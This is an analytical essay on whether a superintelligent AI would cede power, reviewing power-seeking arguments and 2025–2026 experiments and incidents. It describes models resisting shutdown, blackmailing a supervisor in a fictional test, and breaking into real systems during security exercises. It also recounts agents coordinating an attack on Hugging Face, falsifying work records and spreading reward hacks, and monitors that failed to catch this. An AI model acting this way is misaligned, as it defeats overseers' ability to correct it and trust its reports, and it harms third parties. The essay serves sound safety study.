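|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as many paperclips as possible | 1 | 0 | 80 | 5 | 1 | 75 | Keeps power |
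| Wants 32 paperclips | 99.9 | 0 | 99.99 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.89 | Cedes |
| Wants to end disease, and wants people to govern themselves | 60 | 50 | 95 | 5 | 110 | 90 | Cedes |

The first agent could turn 80% of the available resources into paperclips if it kept power, but people would let it use only 1% if it gave power up. It would fight to keep power even if it expected to lose, as long as its chance of winning was above 7.5%. This assumes that losing would leave it with nothing and that fighting would lower its payoff by the equivalent of 5% of the resources, whether it won or lost.

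The second agent cedes power by a margin of 0.01. It gains almost nothing from power, so a slight drawback is enough to make it cede. If keeping power had no drawback, it would keep it, for the same reason that Bostrom's agent goes on counting. A godlike intelligence might need very little effort to control people, so modest goals alone would be a weak safeguard.

The third agent cares about self-rule, so it accepts that people will cure fewer diseases than it would. But it would keep power if it came to think that people would do so badly that P was below 40. An agent that cedes except in emergencies still decides what counts as an emergency, so by the trustee test it has not given up the final say. The third agent would give up the final say only if H were large enough to outweigh any mistake people might make, or if it didn't decide by adding up scores.

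H is also separate from kindness. An agent that cared only about people's welfare would have an H of zero, and it would keep power if it thought it could look after them better than they could themselves. This does not settle whether a wise or kind mind would come to value human self-rule.

Arguments for instrumental convergence also depend on what it means to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Power may promote a goal compared with having no power, but not compared with a third option. The inequality compares only keeping power with giving it to people, and an agent might do better than either by sharing it.

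### A theorem about staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to express the argument mathematically. A robot at a fork illustrates the idea. If it goes left, it shuts down for good, but if it goes right, it can choose to spend the rest of time in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. The robot has four possible end states, and its reward depends on which one it reaches.

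Suppose someone sets the four rewards at random, drawing each from the same range. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four, and going right is best three times in four. If there were 99 end states on the right, going right would be best 99% of the time.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 9 and the other three states are worth 5, 3 and 1, so the robot should go left. If shutdown and the kitchen swap rewards, it should go right. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown is best in 6 of them, so the robot should go right in the other 18.

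Turner and colleagues prove similar results for much more complicated environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to these states favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

Power here means how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, an agent with only one place to go gets 1/2 on average, and one that can pick the better of two gets 2/3. This is closer to Bales's power-to than to his power-over, since an agent could have a lot of it without controlling anybody.

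The result about shutdown rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts perfectly for its goal.
- It cares about its average reward over an endless future, so brief gains and losses along the way don't matter.
- Shutdown is a single state that it can't leave.
- Every way of assigning the rewards counts equally.

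Later work relaxed the second assumption. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend the result to any agent that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, and to many that choose in other ways, as long as changing their settings can direct them toward different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this result to trained systems, but only insofar as they optimise the reward used to train them. Whether they do is one of the main points of disagreement.

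Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random and usually try to choose good ones. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

### What the theorem counts

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the theorem depends on how one counts states. In a simple version of his objection, the robot at the fork can choose one of ten colours for a small light that stays on after it shuts down. There are now ten end states on the left, where the robot shuts down, and three on the right. With random rewards, adding the light therefore makes shutdown the best choice 10 times in 13, or about 77% of the time.

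Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the point with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the theorem is a good guide to real agents, people could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But real agents might see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, in which case the number of states would be a poor guide to what they will do.

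The second option is much more plausible, and it seriously weakens the theorem as a forecast. But it doesn't affect Omohundro's example, because the chess robot avoids Dreamland, however many states it has, on the grounds that nobody plays chess there.

### If goals were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, the assumption that seems most favourable to Bostrom. He then asks what such an agent, which he calls Sia, would probably do.

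He first separates what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building advanced technology first would delay the milk.

He then proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is consistent with the three-in-four result because the robot that goes right gets to pick its favourite of three places. If chance picked the place, going right would beat shutdown only half the time. An agent with random desires is therefore no more likely to prefer staying switched on than shutting down, unless staying on gives it more to choose from.

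Gallow does find three ways in which Sia's choices would lean:

1. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
2. In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
3. She is more likely to choose acts that allow her more choices later.

To see why the second is true, suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between A and B, or change them so that she will choose A. There are three possible outcomes: A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with new desires. She keeps her desires in two of the three, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she keeps them is two in three.

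These leanings don't amount to a drive to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers her the same choice again if she lives. If Sia picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, she would probably play, because roulette leads to more choices. The leanings may also be slight. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has three possible acts, and she picks the one that leaves least to chance 38% of the time and the one that leaves most to chance 29% of the time.

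Gallow concludes that all this gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. That seems fair for an agent deciding whether to seize power, but it is less reassuring about one that already has it. Much of his case depends on the drawbacks and risks of pursuing power, and an agent in charge has already faced most of them. The second and third leanings also favour staying in charge, because if the agent ceded control, people could change its desires and it would usually have fewer choices.

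The agent would still only lean towards keeping power, and this doesn't imply that it would harm anyone. Gallow points out that a world without people might offer the agent fewer choices, because the presence of other thinking beings gives it more decisions to make. An agent with random goals might therefore keep its power without getting rid of people.

### Goals that come from training

Developers train AI systems to do what people want, and nobody intends to give a superintelligence random goals, so the important question is how badly training could go wrong.

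Thorstad argues that an AI would have to be severely misaligned before people needed to fear it. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for fearing AI therefore has to show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that people permanently and catastrophically lost theirs, not just that power is useful to an AI or that it would seek some.

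Thorstad also doubts that swapping values around is a good guide to what an agent could easily have become. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more crimes he could commit against her than ways to help her, but that doesn't mean it is only luck that he isn't a criminal. He thinks a superintelligence with a decent education would likewise learn that it is better to shut down than to disempower humanity.

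There is real evidence that training goes wrong, but much of what Thorstad discusses comes from very simple systems. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a much wider range of situations. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

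That last test shows very little, because a system can know what people value without being motivated by it, and a system that wanted power would have strong reason to give the same answer. Experiments that measure what models do are better evidence.

Small errors in an agent's values can also matter more when the stakes are very large. Thorstad calls one version of this "rapid swamping", in which an agent cares so much about some achievable goal that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. For example, an AI might put a value of one million on human self-rule and only a millionth on each extra paperclip. In a workshop, it would never overrule anyone. Given the resources to make two trillion paperclips, it would value them at two million and take over. Tests on small decisions might not reveal the problem, because they would involve too few paperclips to outweigh self-rule.

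### Intelligence without ambition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has long argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that the two go together in humans because we evolved by competing with one another. Turner and colleagues list Pinker among those who think worries about power-seeking may come from treating machines like people.

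Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and he also warns against expecting machines to have human passions, but they disagree about what follows. Pinker's point is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine with the temperament of a dictator. But the chess robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it even though it has no wish to dominate. To answer Bostrom, Pinker needs something more like Thorstad's claim that well-trained systems would not want anything badly enough to take power for it.

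In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged open letters about AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker's first argument, that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

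Alexander replies that he needs only a much simpler claim, that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense and that one will at some point surpass people. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training. In a 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would soon manage sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but they did. Alexander says an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids.

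Alexander has the stronger argument here, though Pinker is right that even a superintelligence would need to observe and experiment. But this part of their debate is about ability. An AI that outdoes people at everything could still want nothing that conflicts with human rule, so Pinker could be right about an AI's ambitions even if he is wrong about its abilities.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI puts the whole case into six premises about what will happen by 2070. In 2021 he gave each a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

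| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
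| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. By late 2026 companies were selling capable agents and competing hard to build better ones, so the first two premises look close to certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives about 10%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is far more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in a 2025 book. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's best-known summary of the danger, that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

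MIRI and Carlsmith disagree on the third and fifth premises. On the third, Carlsmith thought building aligned agents would probably not be much harder than building misaligned ones, while MIRI thinks a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. On the fifth, Carlsmith gave people a 60% chance of stopping the problem before they lost all power, while MIRI thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Raising the third, fourth and fifth premises to 95%, and the first two to 100%, would bring the overall probability to about 81%. This calculation, which does not use MIRI's figures, shows how much of the gap a few premises can explain.

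Carlsmith and MIRI also aren't discussing quite the same event. Carlsmith's agents need not be superintelligent, and people have a better chance of stopping weaker ones. MIRI's claim is about what happens if people build superintelligence with today's methods, and MIRI thinks governments could stop them from building it. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment but, unlike Carlsmith and MIRI, doubts that it will be severe enough to make AI systems pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

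### Where people disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They sorted the steps in each argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired optimists with pessimists, the two sides directly contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs.

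Most of these disagreements were about forecasts and causes rather than current facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects abilities to improve gradually, new techniques to spread quickly and people's own AI assistants to protect them from hostile systems. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug.

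Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The language models also had to fill in missing steps in about three quarters of the arguments. Still, the pattern fits the written debate well. Bostrom, Gallow, Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree mainly about how training affects an agent's goals and what those goals would lead it to do. Experiments could help answer both questions.

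LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure, which is harder to test in advance. If they could, an AI that refused to give up power would be a serious incident, and its makers would build the next one differently. If they couldn't, people would have no chance to correct the design after the first refusal, so they would have to get P + H right before they knew whether they had.

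## What today's AI systems do when control is at stake

No AI has ever been able to keep control of the planet against people's wishes, so nobody has seen what one would choose. Researchers can only observe what present systems do when somebody tries to stop them, or when finishing a task would require breaking a rule. Whether a much more capable system would do the same depends largely on why present systems do it.

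### Grading the evidence

In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a review of the experiments. They say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They consider only cases in which the system itself seeks power, which excludes gradual delegation, such as that of a power grid. They took eight properties that would contribute to such a loss from earlier accounts of how it might happen, then assessed 19 studies of those properties.

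Each study was assessed on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. Some studies bore on several properties, so they received several assessments.

| Property | Assessments for and against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
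| Goal misgeneralisation (a wrong goal that happened to work in training) | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people grade the work) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
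| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to get a result) | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

The overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Many of the studies found worrying behaviour, but in artificial settings, and none got the top mark for applying to the real world. Stricter marking would reduce most of the properties to "speculative", though deception would keep its rating. More generous marking would raise agency and deception to "highly plausible" and reverse the verdict on situational awareness.

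The review is careful, but it is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. It covers models from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues say that weak evidence about them sets no limit on what stronger models might do. None of the eight properties covers cooperation among many AI systems, which mattered a great deal in the largest incident of 2026.

### Asking a model to stop

The best-known shutdown experiment began in 2025 at Palisade Research, where Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for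 o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models sometimes fail to allow a shutdown. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately allowed the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. When told in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the instructions also explained how to comply and made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths task, it complied every time. It still did so when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

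The model's written reasoning suggests that it was often unsure what the test was. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game may assume the warning is another puzzle.

Another experiment from 2025 is harder to explain this way. Anthropic gave Claude 4 fictional company emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair. A reader of the DeepMind post points out that most of the models in that study still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails said their replacement would have the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests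 and distrust of the set-up. Uuk and colleagues add that harmful action was the only way to avoid replacement in the scenario, so a model may have treated it as a problem with one solution.

Newer models do much better. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took records of programming work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and noted what the model did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models, which failed to stop in about 2% of them. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the person in charge. In smaller trials, the researchers removed the check or hid fake stop requests in files that the model had to read. These are the results for one set of tasks:

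| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

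Without the check, Fable 5 looks much less obedient than Gemini. But Gemini also stopped for most of the fake orders, and anyone who can insert a sentence into a file can control a system like that. An AI that yields to people has to work out who is entitled to give the order, so some refusals show good judgement.

In tests based on real programmers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine. In nearly a fifth of all failures in these tests, the model agreed to stop but then chose the wrong response, and in more than a quarter it put the task first. In another set of tasks, Kimi treated a budget warning that told it to stop immediately as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

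Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether a model stops when asked. A model that talked its operator out of ever asking would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that came with the task, so a model with a lasting goal of its own might behave differently.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The models had been told that the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests.

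Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it changed its mind in September after a longer investigation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Investigators reran it from points in the record with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. It became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

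When the investigators showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the work that had led up to it, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the models' behaviour well. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called the models' conduct reckless.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns with hints that the company was not. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, although in most reruns it kept going.

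Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. This is good evidence against a secret plan. But one of Anthropic's automated monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted its conclusion that nothing real was at stake, and missed the attack. A system can evidently mislead its overseers unintentionally if it has first reached a convenient conclusion itself.

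In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

That summer, the British AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a configuration error can't account for everything that happened.

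### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident in July was much larger, and the agents in it worked together. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had made, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

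The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete by permitted means. They tried to pass anyway. They believed an automated grader would read the record of their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They also figured out how to falsify parts of the record. About 7% of the records investigators examined contained false entries, though those they noticed were all small trials.

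A drive to survive explains very little of this behaviour. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the task, and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. That inclination may have come from OpenAI training the agents to cooperate in certain cases, but testing this was outside the scope of the investigation.

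Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. This is an uncomfortable position for an independent inquiry, similar to that of the Chinese emperors who depended on the people who filtered their reports.

Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She is right about the coordination in particular. Earlier arguments that copies of an AI could combine their work relied on hypothetical cases, but in this incident hundreds of agents divided up a project, assigned one another tasks and made progress that the investigators doubt any of them could have made alone.

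### How cheating spreads

A study published in November suggests how a group of agents can go wrong even when most of its members would behave well alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it, so an honest agent had to fail or report the fault. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

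In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, while 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted did so. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents also cheated when working alone. When their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The same explicit ban applied in both cases. The agents seem to have judged what was allowed more by what the system would accept than by the rule itself, which is a problem for anyone hoping to control AI mainly by writing rules.

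Cheating could also carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record of teammates' work. But it did not always carry over. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating in some settings. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

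### Survival, zeal, confusion or play

These results allow at least four explanations, which lead to different predictions about an AI that held real power.

If the models valued survival for its own sake, a powerful one would have a lasting reason to stop people from switching it off. The blackmail experiment best fits this explanation, but the DeepMind results and the agents that sacrificed their own runs count against it.

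Overzealous pursuit of the task fits far more of the evidence, including Kimi's hurry to finish, the search for a passing score and Mythos 5's convenient interpretation of its surroundings. An overzealous AI might give up control quite readily once it finished its task, but some of the tasks people would most like to give a superintelligence, such as preventing war, have no end point.

Ambiguous instructions explain much of the shutdown resistance of 2025, but many agents in Vaid's experiments and in the OpenAI test did things their instructions clearly prohibited. A powerful AI therefore might not yield even if the right people clearly told it to.

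The models may also have been playing a role in what they took to be a puzzle or a drill. That is reassuring when the setting is a laboratory test, but it didn't protect the organisations that Claude broke into while treating the real world as a drill.

Of the four explanations, zeal seems the best in general, though one of the others is often involved too. People still disagree about how worrying that is. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one reader argues that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its maths is already showing instrumental convergence, and that the same logic will apply to nearly any goal people give it. A member of the DeepMind team replies that a goal set by the instructions is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because people could also instruct the model to put obedience first. That reply is persuasive as long as models follow such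 instructions. They did in DeepMind's test, but models broke explicit rules in Vaid's experiments and at OpenAI, where breaking them looked like the way to pass.

### Models that the public hasn't seen

The public evidence may also be out of date, because the companies' strongest models are unreleased. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

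If that is accurate, things have gotten worse since September, when Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. But Mills gives no test results and the sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens or what prompts it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Neither company denied the problem in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. The report is decent evidence that well-placed people are alarmed, but weaker evidence of what the models would do with power.

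### From systems that would lose to one that could win

A current AI system that tried to keep the final say would almost certainly fail, so the attempt is worth very little to it. In the inequality P + H ≥ K − C, this gives it reason to yield even if H, the value it places on human rule, is zero. Good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence about H, the term that would matter most in a superintelligence.

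A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether a system can bide its time. Let p be the probability, before any tests, that a system would keep power if it could. Let s be the chance that such a system obeys a given request to stop. If a loyal system always obeys, then after n requests obeyed in a row:

probability that it would keep power = p × sⁿ ÷ (p × sⁿ + 1 − p)

This example starts with a 20% probability that an AI system seeks power, and assumes that a system that doesn't would obey every shutdown request. If a power-seeking system is impulsive and obeys only 70% of requests, ten obeyed in a row reduce the probability to about 0.7%. If it is patient and obeys 99%, the same ten reduce it only to about 18%. Shutdown tests are therefore much better at detecting impulsive power-seeking systems than patient ones, and a superintelligence that wanted power would have good reason to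 be patient.

Today's failures carry over to stronger systems better than today's successes, but not all of them do. A stronger system would presumably be less likely to misread its instructions or mistake a shutdown notice for a puzzle. But more intelligence might only supply better excuses for biased reasoning, because Mythos 5 could already read the evidence correctly when it had no task to protect. Reward gaming could also persist, since developers train stronger models by rewarding them for passing tests, and Mills reports that more capable models get better at exploiting this.

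Of the traits seen in today's AI systems, demonstrated abilities are the most likely to carry over to a superintelligence. Agents have already coordinated in large numbers and falsified records of their own work, and a superintelligence could surely do both better. Investigators would be less likely to notice its concealment, so finding none would be weaker evidence that it was hiding nothing.

No experiment can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over. Uuk and colleagues suspect that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible research may never produce evidence that applies fully to the outside world. Researchers can stage a false opportunity, but this works only if the system believes it is real. Biyani and colleagues asked other AI models to rate how much their shutdown tests looked like tests. Those built from standard benchmarks scored at least 0.95 out of 1, while those built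 from real programmers' sessions scored 0.79, about the same as genuine use. Using records of real work can therefore make a shutdown test hard to recognise, but there are no records of an AI being offered control of the planet, so researchers can't use this method to build a convincing test of whether it would give up that control.

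## Whether a wise or kind superintelligence would give power back

A superintelligence might be brilliant without being good, or it might be good and conclude that people were better off under its rule. Experiments can't show what it would do with control of the planet, so some people rely on the hope that a more intelligent mind would be more moral and would see that it should not rule over others. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a related assumption, seldom stated, that AI systems will become safer and more moral as they perform better.

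### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. A superintelligence could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's defence of the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word. The thesis sounds much less strange with that word, since few people would expect an efficient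 sand counter to stop wanting to count sand.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept this, because the man might still plan superbly. Similarly, even if every fully rational being would be good, a superintelligence could be extremely capable without being fully rational in that sense.

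The thesis concerns which minds are possible, but people may be much more likely to build some of them than others. A superintelligence trained on human writing might share many human values. Its good character would then come from its training, and developers couldn't count on producing that character just by making the system more intelligent.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung considers reasons to think that intelligence and morality go together. The philosopher Peter Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that learning about values and learning about facts may depend on each other. In a summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis.

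Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were prominent exceptions. They campaigned against what they called "Jewish physics". Even a strong correlation among scientists would be weak evidence about machines, because the scientists were human. They had depended on other people since birth and had felt shame and pity long before they learned physics.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

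Dung's main reply is that moral understanding is an ability, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still want only to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but, like the chess robot, would have no motive to change it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

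Olle Häggström has set out an argument that would link knowing what is right to caring about it. It assumes that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three assumptions are true, a superintelligence would seem bound to be moral.

Moral realism and internalism are both respectable views. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who study the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

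But internalism offers less protection than it seems to. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that the professor's moral judgements are sincere. If a machine declared that killing is wrong while killing people, strict internalism would imply that it didn't mean what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting." Milder internalists say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or rational in practice, and a superintelligence might be neither.

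Dung leaves open whether some abilities require particular goals. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any simple aim, such as a high score in a video game, even if the best way to score is to move in circles forever. Nobody knows whether they could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence by training a system to pursue almost any aim. If they couldn't, a system's intelligence would be some evidence about its goals, though not necessarily that they were good.

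### Whether it would outgrow its goals

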